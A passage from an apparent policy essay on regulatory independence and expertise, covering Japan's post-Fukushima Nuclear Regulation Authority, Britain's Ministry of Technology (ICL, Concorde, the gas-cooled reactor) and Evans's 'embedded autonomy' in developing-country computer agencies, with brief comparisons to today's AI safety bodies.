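That September, the Japanese parliament passed a law creating its first commission of inquiry made up of outsiders. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician and former president of the Science Council of Japan, chaired it. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* describes the commission's ten members, who included a seismologist, a chemist, two lawyers, a journalist and a resident of the affected area. They held 900 hours of hearings, surveyed evacuees and plant workers, and opened nearly all their meetings to the public. They could demand documents and, if someone refused,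 ask parliament to use its own powers of investigation.

In its July 2012 report, the commission called the accident man-made and described the regulators as captured. It meant that the utilities in effect led NISA, because they knew far more than it did and had used this advantage to delay or weaken new rules. It did not mean that TEPCO had bribed the regulators. TEPCO feared that new requirements would interrupt its plants' operation and help opponents who were suing to close them. NISA had a similar fear, since it had told the courts and the public that the plants were safe.

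This evidence comes much closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof than Olney's letter about the railroads does, because the commission had records of the utilities' lobbying and of the reasons they drafted for the Nuclear Safety Commission. But capture does not explain everything NISA did. It also failed to adopt American safety measures that the utilities did not know about and so could not have lobbied against. In 2011 Chubu Electric, another utility, disclosed that NISA had asked it in 2007 to bring people to a public meeting on nuclear fuel and have them ask favourable questions. Here the regulator was promoting nuclear power and the company was reluctant to help, as one would expect under a dual mandate.

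The government's own inquiry was more cautious. Kan had appointed Yotaro Hatamura, an engineer who studied how accidents happen, to lead it, and had asked its members to work independently of the government. Hatamura (2012) said in *Comments at the Press Conference by Chairperson of the Committee Dr. Hatamura* that the work had taken just over 13 months. To encourage witnesses to speak freely, the committee interviewed them in private and promised not to assign blame.

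The committee concluded in its final recommendations that TEPCO and NISA had both done too little to guard against tsunamis and severe accidents, and had not prepared for a disaster in which many things went wrong at once. It attributed this mainly to a failure to imagine such an event. It found that NISA's staff were so busy with routine inspections and past scandals that they had little time for long-term risks. It too wanted an independent regulator, with staff who could make a career in nuclear safety.

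The 40-minute argument of 2002 fits both explanations, capture and lack of knowledge. TEPCO did not want the calculation done, and NISA was in a poor position to do it alone. Moving the regulator out of METI might have been enough if capture was the main problem. But if NISA mainly lacked knowledge, a new agency with the same staff would have made many of the same mistakes.

### The commission of 2012

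Parliament created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) in June 2012, and it opened that September. The Act on the Establishment of the Nuclear Regulation Authority (2012) cites as a reason for the change that one organisation both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Five commissioners make the NRA's decisions. The prime minister appoints them for five years with the consent of both houses of parliament, and they may not work for a nuclear company or an industry association.

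The prime minister can dismiss a commissioner early only on grounds listed in the Act, such as misconduct or illness. In cases of misconduct or illness, the prime minister must also hear the authority's opinion and get the consent of both houses. Dismissing a commissioner without stating a reason, as President Trump did with Christopher Hanson, would be illegal in Japan.

| | NISA (2001–2012) | NRA (from 2012) |
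|---|---|---|
| Home | METI, which promoted nuclear power | Environment Ministry, as an external body |
| Who decides | The industry minister | Five commissioners |
| Technical experts | Separate body (JNES) from 2003 | In-house since 2014 |
| Staff | About 800, fewer than half on nuclear safety | 485 at first; 1,064 in 2025 |

Most of the first staff came from NISA. The Act's "no-return rule" bars them from moving back to offices that promote nuclear power, so that they would not be thinking about their next job at METI. But it allowed exceptions for the first five years. Sekine reported in *METI ties to continue at new nuclear regulatory agency* that the rule would at first apply to only seven senior officials out of 485. Japan's Cabinet Office records that the authority decided in September 2015 how to apply the rule.

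The rule restricts where officials can go after the authority but does not stop it from recruiting them from the ministry. In 2022 former METI officials held the three top posts in the authority's secretariat, its permanent staff. CNIC's *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026), a statement by an anti-nuclear group, reports that regulated companies and their subcontractors have also lent the NRA staff, some of whom work in its licensing departments. These staff are not allowed to handle their own company's business, and CNIC accepts that their share of the workforce is not especially high.

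A strict no-return rule also has drawbacks, because it closes off promotions elsewhere and may deter good candidates. Britain has no such rule for AISI. Japan's rule is meant to prevent moves like Oliver Ilott's from the institute to DSIT, which also promoted AI.

In March 2014 the NRA absorbed JNES, which roughly doubled its staff. For the first time, the people who analysed a reactor's safety worked for the commissioners who would decide on it. The NRA also opened a training centre.

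### Approvals, a refusal and a missed deception

The NRA issued much stricter rules in July 2013, covering tsunamis, earthquakes, loss of power and severe accidents, and applied them to existing plants. Utilities had to show that a reactor complied before restarting it. By the end of 2025 the NRA had approved 18 reactors. Fifteen had restarted by late 2026, compared with 54 in service before the accident.

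A reactor can stay shut for years after the NRA approves it. The NRA approved two reactors at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2017. From 2021 until December 2023, it banned TEPCO from moving fuel there because an employee had entered the control room with a colleague's identity card and intruder alarms had been out of order. TEPCO then needed local consent, and it restarted the first of the two reactors in 2026. *Japan's Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart* (Paraskova, 2026) reports that TEPCO has since delayed restarting a second reactor because of a construction problem.

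In November 2024 the NRA refused a restart for the first time. It rejected Tsuruga 2, on the Sea of Japan coast, because the commissioners could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor. During the review the NRA had noticed that the owner, Japan Atomic Power, had rewritten descriptions of its rock samples. The company had admitted in 2008 that another fault, about 250 metres from the reactor buildings, was active, but NISA, the regulator at the time, let it keep running Tsuruga 2 under the older rules.

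The NRA did less well in its review of Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant. In 2023 it broadly accepted the company's estimate of the strongest shaking the plant might face. In early 2025 an informant told the NRA that Chubu had chosen its earthquake data improperly, and in January 2026 the company disclosed the problem. Japan Today's *Chubu Electric withdraws applications for Hamaoka nuclear reactors restart* reports that Chubu gave up its attempt to restart two reactors after an inquiry by outside lawyers. The NRA stopped the review once it learned of the manipulation, but its experts had not found the problem themselves, since even a regulator with a thousand staff can judge only the data it sees.

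### Complaints from both sides

When IAEA reviewers returned in January 2016, they praised the new regulator's independence and openness but said it needed stronger technical competence before more plants restarted (IAEA, 2016). Fox News' *Japan to raise nuke safety check competency per IAEA review* reports that Japan's 150 inspectors took a two-week course, while the 1,000 American inspectors had two years of training. The NRA promised to nearly double its inspectors and send some to the United States. A reformed inspection system, with free access to plants, started in 2020, so the 2007 complaint was dealt with only after 13 years and a disaster.

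Utilities and politicians mostly complain about delay. The target for a restart review is two years, but the one for Tomari 3, in Hokkaido, took twelve. The company caused some of the delay because it struggled to prove that geological faults near the plant were inactive. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party, in its 2023 recommendations on nuclear safety regulation, suggested that reviews are also slow because the commissioners examine technical details themselves. The party wanted staff to draft the reviews and commissioners to rule on them, as in the United States. That would probably be quicker, but close involvement by expert commissioners is the clearest improvement on Terasaka's NISA.

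Campaigners have the opposite complaint. In *Deteriorating Nuclear Regulation*, written for Friends of the Earth Japan, Mitsuta (2026) argues that the authority coaches companies until they pass, and that it repeatedly meets their trade body but never meets critical experts or citizens' groups.

The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident, a private inquiry ten years after the disaster, had a different worry, which it called "homework style" regulation. The authority sets the tasks, the company completes them, and everyone then treats the plant as safe. The inquiry preferred that the authority set a goal, such as preventing harm to residents, and let companies work out how to meet it. Companies could then no longer use a completed checklist as proof of safety, but the authority would need even more expertise to tell whether they had met the goal.

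### Looser rules, 2022 to 2026

After the accident, parliament limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one extension of up to 20, and put the limit in the law that the NRA enforces. In August 2022, with energy prices high, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida asked for reactors to be allowed to run longer. According to the official account, the commissioners took up the matter in late September and heard from METI's energy agency on 5 October. In an analysis for CNIC of leaked documents, Matsukubo (2022) shows that the secretariat had assigned three officials to the matter by 1 September, so staff were preparing for METI's policy before the commissioners had publicly asked them to.

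The commissioners approved the change in February 2023 by four votes to one. The dissenter, Akira Ishiwatari, the geologist responsible for earthquake and tsunami reviews, said that no new scientific finding justified it. According to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association, the NRA now inspects each reactor for ageing at 30 years and every ten years after that, while the 60-year limit moves to a law under METI, which can exclude certain shutdown periods from the count. A reactor with ten excluded years could run until 70 years after it opened. In the majority's favour, age alone does not make a reactor unsafe and the new checks are more regular, but METI, which promotes nuclear power, now decides when a reactor is too old.

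The NRA also relaxed its deadline for backup control facilities that could cool a reactor after a terrorist attack. Utilities originally had until 2018, but the NRA later gave them five years from approval of each plant's construction plan. It enforced this deadline in 2020, when a reactor at Sendai shut down because its facility was late. In April 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Rule on N-Plant Antiterror Facility Deadline* (2026), the commissioners agreed to count the five years from the start of operation instead. Ziegler (2026), in *Japan verlängert die Fristen für Anti-Terror-Anlagen in Atomkraftwerken*, reports that the August extension prevented a shutdown. The change gives Tohoku Electric's reactor at Onagawa, whose deadline was December 2026, about three more years. Reactors that have not restarted gain even more time because their five years have not begun.

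### What changed besides the regulator

The comparison holds much constant, but it cannot separate the effects of independence, in-house experts and the no-return rule, because all three came within two years. It suggests that together they made a difference, and Tsuruga is the best example.

But the disaster also turned public opinion against nuclear power and made judges and local governments more willing to keep reactors shut. Even NISA became stricter after March 2011. If parliament had left NISA inside METI, the agency would probably still have demanded higher sea walls.

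A better regulator might not have prevented the accident. In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state did not have to compensate evacuees, because a sea wall based on the 2002 assessment would probably not have stopped the 2011 tsunami, which was larger than predicted and came from more directions. One of the four judges dissented, arguing that the government could also have required watertight buildings. Companies under the same regulator also fared differently. Tohoku Electric had built Onagawa on ground almost 15 metres high. At Tokai 2, Japan Atomic Power had recently raised a wall around the cooling pumps, which saved two of the plant's three emergency generators.

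Changes in regulation over time may help to separate the regulator's influence from that of the disaster. If the memory of Fukushima made regulation strict, the rules should loosen as that memory fades, as Weingast's model predicts when voters lose interest. The changes since 2022 fit that pattern, but the refusal at Tsuruga doesn't, because it came 13 years after the accident, when the government wanted more reactors running.

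## How Britain's Ministry of Technology became a sponsor of industry

Few democracies have put as much technical skill under one minister as Britain did in its Ministry of Technology, or Mintech, which lasted from October 1964 to October 1970. Mintech ran laboratories and employed thousands of engineers, but it also had to represent a growing number of industries. By the end, it was still paying for an airliner that some of its top officials wanted to cancel.

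### A growing list of industries

In 1963 Harold Wilson, then leader of the opposition, told the Labour Party conference that a new Britain would be "forged in the white heat" of a scientific revolution. In the same sentence, quoted in ConservativeHome's *White hot heat of the technological Cummings* (2020), he ruled out restrictive practices and outdated methods on either side of industry. Wilson won the October 1964 election and that month created the Ministry of Technology (Mintech) to bring advanced technology into British firms.

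The first minister, Frank Cousins, led the country's largest trade union and had never sat in Parliament. He disagreed with the government's economic policy and resigned in July 1966. Tony Benn, who had run the Post Office, took over and stayed until Labour lost the election of June 1970.

Mintech soon acquired the Atomic Energy Authority, which designed Britain's reactors and its nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the Authority had more than 41,000 employees and spent about a third of the government's civil research money. In 1965 Mintech also took over a group of civil laboratories, including the National Physical Laboratory. But Wilson had also made Mintech the sponsor of four industries, and The National Archives' *Records of the Ministry of Technology* lists the industries added later.

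| Date | What Mintech took over | Firms and projects that came with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1964–65 | Atomic Energy Authority, civil laboratories, and sponsorship of computers, electronics, machine tools and telecommunications | The advanced gas-cooled reactor; British computer makers |
| 1966 | The rest of mechanical and electrical engineering, shipbuilding, investment grants | Engineering firms and shipyards |
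| February 1967 | Ministry of Aviation | Aircraft makers, Concorde, the aircraft laboratory at Farnborough |
| 1969 | Ministry of Power; industrial policy from the Department of Economic Affairs | State electricity and steel industries; a state body that promoted mergers |

Some of these acquisitions were hard to redirect. In March 1968 an MP asked how Mintech would move laboratories such as Farnborough from military to civil research. A junior minister replied that their primary purpose was still defence, according to Parliament's official record (Hansard, 1968).

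That June, Benn told MPs that the longer he thought about his job, the less he saw it as being about research. Hansard records him saying that the ministry "really exists to help to make money for Britain" and that everything else it did had to serve that purpose. Britain was importing more than it could comfortably pay for, so Benn judged industries largely by what they could export or what imports they could replace. Each transfer in the table therefore gave Mintech more firms whose orders and jobs it had to worry about.

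### ICL

Computing was one of the first four industries that Mintech sponsored. In 1965 Cousins offered up to £5 million to International Computers and Tabulators (ICT), the leading British maker of business machines, to help it launch a new range. The government also promised to buy British computers whenever it reasonably could. Mintech wanted ICT to merge with its rival English Electric Computers, because both were tiny compared with the American company IBM.

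The merger stalled for two years because the firms' machines were incompatible and neither firm's customers would accept being abandoned. In 1967 the companies asked a group of their own experts, whom Benn called "the wise men", to look for a solution. The group concluded that the merged firm could design a new range of machines that could take over work from both old ones. Benn said that Mintech had played a full part in the technical discussions, but the judgement that made the merger possible came from employees of the firms that would receive the money.

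Benn announced the new company, International Computers Limited (ICL), in March 1968. The government promised it £17 million, made up of £13.5 million in research grants and £3.5 million for 10.5% of the shares. Hansard also records Benn's estimate that ICL would be one-twentieth the size of IBM.

Benn had seen the company's sales and profit forecasts and had paid the accountants Cooper Brothers to examine them. MPs could not see them because competitors would have found them useful. David Price, a Conservative MP with small shareholdings in two of the merging companies and many IBM employees among his constituents, supported the merger in principle but complained that the House had to take its prospects on trust. He also doubted that Britain was a big enough market and wanted a European partner for ICL. At the end of 1967, Britain had about 1,400 of the Western world's some 50,000 computers,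 and the United States had 35,000. Benn had already told another MP that the British merger had to come first, because leaving two very small firms to pursue different technologies would have been a great mistake.

The merger also cast doubt on Mintech's impartiality as an adviser. Its Computer Advisory Service helped public bodies choose computers. In Hansard, Benn described the service's advice as objective and said it also drew attention to the merits of British machines. Price quoted the journalist Rex Malik, who thought it invidious to ask civil servants for an objective technical recommendation and then expect them to favour British products. Once the merger order took effect in July 1968, the officials giving the advice worked for a shareholder in the main British supplier.

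Governments kept supporting ICL mainly because it was the only large British-owned maker of business computers. In 1981 even Margaret Thatcher's government, which disliked industrial subsidies, guaranteed £200 million of ICL's loans. The Japanese company Fujitsu bought control of ICL in 1990.

The History of Government blog's *The Industrial Reorganisation Corporation and the 1968 reorganisation of British manufacturing* (2019) blames the ICL merger and two other big mergers of 1968 on a "blind faith" that large firms would be more competitive. The criticism best fits the electrical company GEC, where a senior manager said in 1969 that its merger had in effect created 180 medium-sized companies. ICL produced its new range in 1974 and survived for decades in a market that defeated several larger American firms. The ICL merger looks like a reasonable gamble for £17 million, though Mintech had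 little means of judging the odds itself.

### Concorde

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build a supersonic airliner, under a treaty that had no provision for withdrawal. Mintech inherited the project when it absorbed the Ministry of Aviation in 1967. The idea had come from state engineers. *When Missions Fail* (Kelsey, 2023) uses government files to show that the aircraft companies at first resisted it because they doubted that supersonic airliners would be profitable.

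The state engineers still had great influence over the project. James Hamilton, who ran Mintech's Concorde division, was a specialist in wing design who had spent 13 years at Farnborough. R. R. Duddy, a director in the division, had worked there for nearly 25. Hamilton and Duddy continued to support Concorde after other senior officials at Mintech had concluded that its engineers and factories would be better employed elsewhere.

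The Treasury had expected since 1962 that Concorde's costs would rise and that it could not compete with ordinary jets. Its defenders in government argued that the aircraft industry could not survive without it, and hardly any of them claimed it would make money. In January 1965, when ministers were also planning to cancel the TSR-2 bomber, the aviation minister Roy Jenkins warned that the British Aircraft Corporation could not withstand losing both. By 1969 the Cabinet wanted to leave the European Airbus project, and feared that dropping Concorde too would make Britain look like an unreliable partner. The Cabinet minister Barbara Castle wrote in her diary that most ministers thought they could not cancel Concorde before an election but should aim to do so immediately afterwards.

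In June 1970, after Labour lost the election, Mintech's officials told their new Conservative minister, Geoffrey Rippon, that "Concorde is not an economic project". Cancelling it would save about £150 million, roughly £2 billion in 2023 prices. The other plausible course was to wait for flights at twice the speed of sound in 1971, but they warned that by then the government would have spent too much to stop. Officials at the Board of Trade, which oversaw the state airlines, told their minister, Michael Noble, to argue for cancellation. Foreign Office officials thought that withdrawing would do little harm to Britain's negotiations to join the European Economic Community.

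Little of this reached the Cabinet. Rippon, who had been a junior aviation minister when the project began, wrote that it was too early to judge Concorde's prospects and stressed its foreign earnings, contrary to his officials' advice. In his paper, Noble avoided the question of whether to continue. The prime minister, Edward Heath, was unimpressed by both papers and complained that nobody in government could analyse such a decision as a whole.

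Mintech passed the first of the four tests for a technical body, because its officials could judge the project's claims and reached what now looks like the right conclusion. But they could not publish it, and they could get it to the Cabinet only through a minister who disagreed.

In 1971 Heath set up the Central Policy Review Staff, a small unit that advised the whole Cabinet. Its head, Victor Rothschild, reported that November that Concorde was "a commercial disaster" and should never have been started, but he recommended continuing it for political reasons. The government had rescued Rolls-Royce, which made Concorde's engines, from bankruptcy in February, and cancelling Concorde would have cast doubt on the rescue. In December 1970 ministers had refused to fund the BAC 3-11, an ordinary wide-bodied airliner, although they accepted that it would have been good for the industry. One reason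 was that they could not afford it alongside Concorde.

In the mid-1960s officials assumed the factories would build 150 Concordes. By 1974 the plan was for 16, and Hansard records nine orders, all from British Airways and Air France. The reduced programme survived only because Benn, now industry secretary and MP for a Bristol constituency near the Concorde factory, fought for it in Cabinet.

### The gas-cooled reactor

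The Atomic Energy Authority had designed Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR), which was cooled by carbon dioxide, while the leading American designs used ordinary water. In February 1965 the Central Electricity Generating Board, the state company that supplied most of England's power, received bids for a new station at Dungeness in Kent, some for AGRs and some for American types. The Board assessed the bids jointly with the Authority, which was therefore helping to judge its own design.

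The two bodies chose the AGR. Fred Lee, the minister of power, told the Commons in May 1965 that Britain had "hit the jackpot" and called the reactor "the greatest break-through of all time" (Hansard, 1965). *They Meant Well* (Myddelton, 2007), a critical history of government projects, puts the AGR's estimated advantage over an American boiling-water reactor at 7%, a small margin for such an uncertain comparison. The bid scaled up the AGR twentyfold, from a 30-megawatt prototype to 600-megawatt units, whereas a 200-megawatt American reactor had been in commercial use for years. The assessment also assumed that an American design would cost about 60% more to build in Britain than in the United States.

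Several officials in different departments had doubts. The Ministry of Power's scientific advisers could not check the comparison because the Generating Board refused to give them the figures. Officials in the ministry's electricity division feared that the design of the pressure vessel, which encloses the reactor, was unfinished and that changes would be expensive. At the Treasury, the economist Alec Cairncross suspected that the assessment was biased, but his colleagues felt they lacked the expertise to challenge it. Kelsey thinks they would have objected much more strongly if they had known what worried the Ministry of Power's engineers. By convention each department gave the Cabinet a single view, so officials in one department seldom learned of doubts in another.

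The advisers had the training to judge the claim but no right to see the evidence, much like an AI safety institute when a developer denies it access to a model.

Mintech was responsible for the Authority and could have given an independent opinion. But when an MP asked in June 1965 for a technical report comparing the costs of reactor types, Cousins replied that the Authority published such information from time to time (Hansard, 1965). After Mintech absorbed the Ministry of Power in 1969, the reactor's designer and its main customer both answered to Benn.

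The chancellor, James Callaghan, gave the main reason for continuing the programme when he overruled his Treasury officials in October 1966. He thought it unwise to disrupt it so early and risk damaging exports. The government could hardly admit to doubts about a reactor it wanted foreign customers to buy, though none ever ordered one.

Problems at Dungeness soon became obvious, but the industry ordered four more stations. The first four stations had three different designs. Dungeness B was due to open in 1970 but produced no power until 1983, and its construction cost more than doubled even after adjusting for inflation. In 1973 the Generating Board itself concluded that AGRs were about 25% more expensive than American-type reactors. The Central Policy Review Staff recommended switching to American designs in 1977, but Benn, by then energy secretary, resisted, and the government authorised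 two more AGR stations in January 1978.

Britain had created a nuclear safety inspectorate in 1959 after a serious fire at the Windscale reactor, and Myddelton considers the civil industry's safety record extremely good. But no independent body checked what the Authority and the Generating Board said about costs. That began to change in the late 1980s, when the Thatcher government tried to sell the power stations and private investors needed to know what they were buying. The Generating Board then raised its provision for dismantling its older reactors and reprocessing their fuel from £2.8 billion to £6.9 billion.

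### Henderson's estimate

David Henderson, formerly chief economist at the Ministry of Aviation, called Concorde and the advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR) "two of the three worst civil investment decisions in the history of mankind". In *Two British Errors* (1977), he put their combined loss at £4.4 billion in 1975 prices, or about £33 billion in 2023 prices. That was more than 12 times what all British universities then spent on research in a year. The AGR accounted for £2.1 billion of the £4.4 billion, which leaves £2.3 billion for Concorde.

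For the AGR, Henderson did not simply add up the bills, because Britain would have needed power stations anyway. He estimated the costs and returns of the AGR programme year by year, did the same for an imagined programme of American-type light-water reactors, and took the difference, with interest. In symbols:

loss = Σ (*A*ₜ − *L*ₜ) × (1 + *r*)^(1975 − *t*)

Here *A*ₜ is the net cost of the AGRs in year *t*, *L*ₜ is the net cost of the alternative and *r* is the interest rate after inflation. The last term gives more weight to early spending, since the country could have invested that money elsewhere, and less to later years. At an illustrative rate of 10%, £100 million spent in 1965 counts as £259 million in 1975. Henderson assumed that the AGRs would be five years late on average and the American-type reactors a year and a half late. Concorde had no equivalent substitute, so its loss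 is essentially what the programme cost, with interest, less what it earned.

The AGR figure therefore depends heavily on reactors that Britain never built. Soft Machines' blog post *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme* points out that £2.1 billion was Henderson's upper estimate and that his light-water reactors were suspiciously cheap. At the price he assumed, the American-type reactor that Britain later built at Sizewell would have cost about £800 million in 1987 prices, but it cost £2 billion. This comparison is a little unfair to Henderson, because Sizewell was the only reactor of its kind in Britain and a series would probably have become cheaper. But it suggests that Britain might have struggled with American designs too.

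The AGRs also kept producing low-carbon electricity into the 2020s, a benefit that hardly anyone counted in 1977. The economist John Kay nevertheless argued in *Britain counts the cost of wasted energy* (2002) that at any time in the quarter-century after Lee announced the choice, Britain would have done best to abandon the programme and write off what it had already spent. Concorde, which retired in 2003 without a successor, has no comparable defence.

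### Failure, or a sceptical ministry

The historian David Edgerton rejects nearly every part of the usual verdict on Wilson's "white heat", that it was a brief, failed attempt to modernise a country whose rulers neglected science. Britain in the 1950s was the scientific leader of Western Europe, and its governments, mostly Conservative, spent lavishly on advanced aircraft and reactors. Lobster's *England and the Aeroplane* quotes Edgerton's description of Mintech as an industry ministry "of much greater scope than any other in the capitalist world", beside which Japan's famous industry ministry was tiny.

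Edgerton also argues that Mintech turned against the prestige projects it had inherited. Its staff found that Britain already spent enough on research, though the ministry had been created partly in the belief that it did not. Labour cancelled the TSR-2, and in 1966 Wilson announced that Britain would withdraw from a European project to build a satellite launcher (Policy@Manchester, 2013). By 1970 Mintech planned to combine the state laboratories and run them largely as a business, with industry deciding what research it needed.

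The officials' advice on Concorde fits Edgerton's account very well, but Mintech's spending on the largest projects changed more slowly than its thinking. The advice also shows that a ministry's scepticism may have little effect when ministers have jobs, exports and diplomatic promises to protect.

Henderson attributed the errors to state engineers, who favoured the projects and monopolised advice to ministers, and to Whitehall's respect for departmental boundaries and anonymity, which kept critics quiet and left no one personally responsible. Kelsey agrees with much of this but finds that the engineers never had a monopoly. The Treasury objected repeatedly, and the ministers who misled the Cabinet in 1970 had not been misled by their officials. Kelsey also disputes Henderson's claim that nobody learned anything, since governments cut Concorde to a fraction of its planned size and gradually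 gave up on British reactor designs.

Both writers use the word "capture", which usually refers to industry's influence over the state, but in these cases the state's own laboratories had pushed the projects. The aircraft companies had doubted Concorde, and parts of the nuclear construction industry wanted to build American reactors under licence. A rule against gifts or job offers from industry would therefore have made no difference. Public employment does not guarantee that experts will be impartial, because engineers can become attached to a design even when they have no financial stake in it.

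Kelsey argues that governments that now want national "missions" in technology should not let the experts who build a thing control the advice on whether to build it. They also need a central unit, like the Central Policy Review Staff, that can collect doubts from every department. And a medium-sized country should usually work with allies instead of trying to overtake the United States. A central unit is a sensible idea, but the Review Staff's own record is mixed. It recommended continuing Concorde, and the government rejected its advice on reactors. The United States abandoned its own supersonic airliner in 1971, which Kelsey attributes partly to the confidence of a country that had just landed on the Moon. The fact that Congress had to vote openly on the money probably also mattered.

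Mintech's main task was never to oversee risk. The questions it got wrong, or answered correctly but without effect, were about cost and sales, where a mistake wastes money. Its history is therefore good evidence of how a sponsor treats unwelcome commercial advice, but we can infer little from it about how Mintech would have treated a warning that people might die. The AEC's handling of its accident studies is better evidence on that question.

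### October 1970

Heath merged Mintech with the Board of Trade in October 1970 to form the Department of Trade and Industry. Mintech had lasted six years, compared with a little over three for the science department that Britain broke up in 2026. Most of Mintech's staff and functions, including the National Physical Laboratory, moved to the new department. Four laboratories, which studied fire, timber, hydraulics and water pollution, went to the Department of the Environment in January 1971. The energy work moved to a separate Department of Energy in 1974, according to Grace's Guide's *Ministry of Technology*.

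The laboratories survived Mintech's abolition, but the plan to combine them was dropped. Heath separated civil from military research and purchasing, which ended the attempt to make the defence laboratories serve civil industry. The number of scientists in government departments fell from around 18,000 in the late 1960s to 7,300 in 1997, though the abolition probably explains little of this thirty-year decline.

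The merger also deprived the government of a useful comparison between aerospace and other industries. Mintech's size had given it too many firms to defend, but it had also let officials ask whether Concorde's engineers would do more good in another industry, and by 1970 some officials were saying they would. Aerospace now went to a new Ministry of Aviation Supply, which was responsible only for aircraft and lasted until the following May.

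## Working with industry without serving it: computer agencies and today's AI ministries

An agency that has little contact with engineers and firms learns little about what they are doing, so keeping officials away from industry would have been a poor remedy for Mintech's troubles. Peter Evans developed the idea of embedded autonomy by comparing how Brazil, India and South Korea tried to build computer industries in the 1970s and 1980s.

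### Embedded autonomy

Evans (1995) argues in *Embedded Autonomy* that a successful agency needs both autonomy and embeddedness, which seem to conflict. Autonomy comes from having its own career system. If an agency recruits on merit and offers long careers, its officials gain more from serving its goals than from doing favours for a company. Embeddedness means regular contact with firms, through which officials learn what is possible and adjust their plans.

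An autonomous agency without contacts in industry has to guess what firms can do, and it cannot rely on them to carry out its plans. An agency with many contacts but no strong organisation of its own cannot resist individual firms when they want to avoid something the industry as a whole needs, such as a common technical standard.

Evans thought that people spent too much time arguing about how much governments should intervene and too little about how. He distinguished four roles that a state can play:

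- as a custodian, it mainly restricts what private firms may do;
- as a "demiurge", it makes ordinary commercial products itself, through state companies;
- as a midwife, it helps new firms to start, for instance by keeping out imports;
- in "husbandry", it helps established firms keep up with foreign rivals, for instance by taking on risky research.

Evans expected midwifery and husbandry to work best. Policing firms and running factories make enemies and take up the time of skilled officials who could otherwise help the industry improve.

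### Brazil, India and South Korea

Brazil's policy began with CAPRE, a small commission the government set up in 1972 to coordinate its own use of computers. Young engineers who wanted Brazil to design its own machines soon gained influence there. In 1975 the government, short of foreign currency, gave CAPRE control over computer imports. When IBM proposed in 1976 to build a minicomputer in Brazil, CAPRE reserved the minicomputer market for Brazilian companies. In 1977 it held a competition and chose three private firms to join the state company COBRA in making minicomputers, at first with foreign technology.

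The military government's intelligence service distrusted these engineers. It investigated them, pushed them out, and in 1979 replaced CAPRE with a new Special Secretariat of Informatics. The secretariat won allies in the opposition parties, and in 1984 Congress wrote the market reserve into law. But as the reserve spread to more products, more Brazilian companies had to use expensive local equipment, and opposition to the reserve grew.

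In a history of the policy's decline, Jeff Seward describes how companies that did serious research lost ground to competitors that smuggled in components or copied foreign technology. Colonel Edison Dytz, who had headed the secretariat and helped design the 1984 law, started a computer consultancy after leaving office. By 1987 he was publicly criticising the policy he had once defended. The reserve ended in 1992.

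India's Department of Electronics had more technical expertise at the top. Founding Fuel's *Removing the impedance for a vibrant electronics industry in India* traces the department to the nuclear programme and the 1962 war with China, which convinced the government that it needed its own electronics. The department opened in 1970, and its first head, M. G. K. Menon, was a physicist who ran a leading research institute. Its scientists knew electronics well but had much weaker ties to private business. They favoured a state company that grew out of the atomic energy programme, and private firms needed a licence to manufacture. IBM left India in 1978 because it would not give up majority ownership of its business there.

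According to *The Indian Electronics Industry*, a paper published by the OECD, the protected industry of those years used inefficient methods to make obsolete, low-quality goods at high cost. The government began to loosen its controls in 1983. Many new firms entered and growth accelerated, though the industry also came to depend more on foreign technology. Software did best. Mistree (2019), in *Making Electronics in India*, puts its export growth after 1990 at 33% a year, which doubles exports about every two and a half years.

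In the 1980s, South Korea's Ministry of Communications had a capable career staff and a strong research institute, ETRI. ETRI designed a digital telephone exchange with four manufacturers, and the state telephone company bought it. Because the manufacturers were already large industrial firms, the state could do the riskiest research and guarantee the first orders without having to run factories.

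| | Brazil | India | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agency | CAPRE, then the Special Secretariat of Informatics | Department of Electronics | Ministry of Communications, with ETRI |
| Typical recruits | Young engineers, then people close to the security services | Scientists from state laboratories | Officials chosen by examination, and research engineers |
| Main method | Reserving the market for local firms | Licensing private firms and favouring a state company | Research and orders to support large private firms |
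| Industry by about 1990 | Worth billions of dollars, strong in bank automation | Some good hardware designs, growing software exports | A world leader in memory chips |

Korea, India and Brazil had all protected their young computer firms from imports, and all three ended up with industries that most economists in 1970 would have thought impossible. Evans attributed Korea's lead to its form of government. *Weekly Reading Interrogations #1* (Peck, Wright and Slez 2005), the notes of a graduate seminar on his book, quotes his diagnoses of "insufficient embeddedness" in India and "fragmentation" in Brazil.

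The same notes contain good objections. One student asked whether Korea simply had better companies, a possibility Evans never properly tested. Evans says Korean firms already had experience in related industries, but he credits earlier government help for that experience too. The geographer Jamie Peck wondered how the book would have looked in 2005, after India's outsourcing boom and the Asian financial crisis. Hindsight is a real danger here, because once an industry has succeeded, it is easy to conclude that its agency had the right mix of contacts and independence.

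Taiwan offers some firmer evidence because outsiders can check some features of its lead agencies. *Building on a swamp* (Cherif, Hasanov and Xie, 2026) describes the Industrial Technology Research Institute, which employed more than 4,000 electronics specialists in the 1980s. It often recruited by competitive examination and paid outside the normal public scale. The government gave the institute's research to private firms, and the annual output of Taiwan's information technology industry rose from about $100 million in 1981 to $6 billion in 1990. The executive funded the institute directly, so legislators could not steer grants to their supporters. But Taiwan was under martial law until 1987, and a democracy would probably not want to copy that arrangement.

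Taiwan's planners judged their success largely by exports, because firms find it hard to fake sales to foreign customers who can buy elsewhere. This gave officials a way to check a firm's claims without matching its expertise. An AI ministry can use the same test to find out whether its subsidies are producing competitive companies, but not whether a model is safe, since a dangerous model may sell very well. Embedded autonomy also served a different purpose in these countries, where officials and firms both wanted the industry to grow, than it would in safety regulation, where officials sometimes have to stop a firm from doing what it most wants to do.

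### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) was the best-known model of an agency with both close ties to industry and a strong career civil service. Its successor, METI, housed Japan's weak nuclear regulator, so MITI's skill at working with industry did not carry over to regulating safety.

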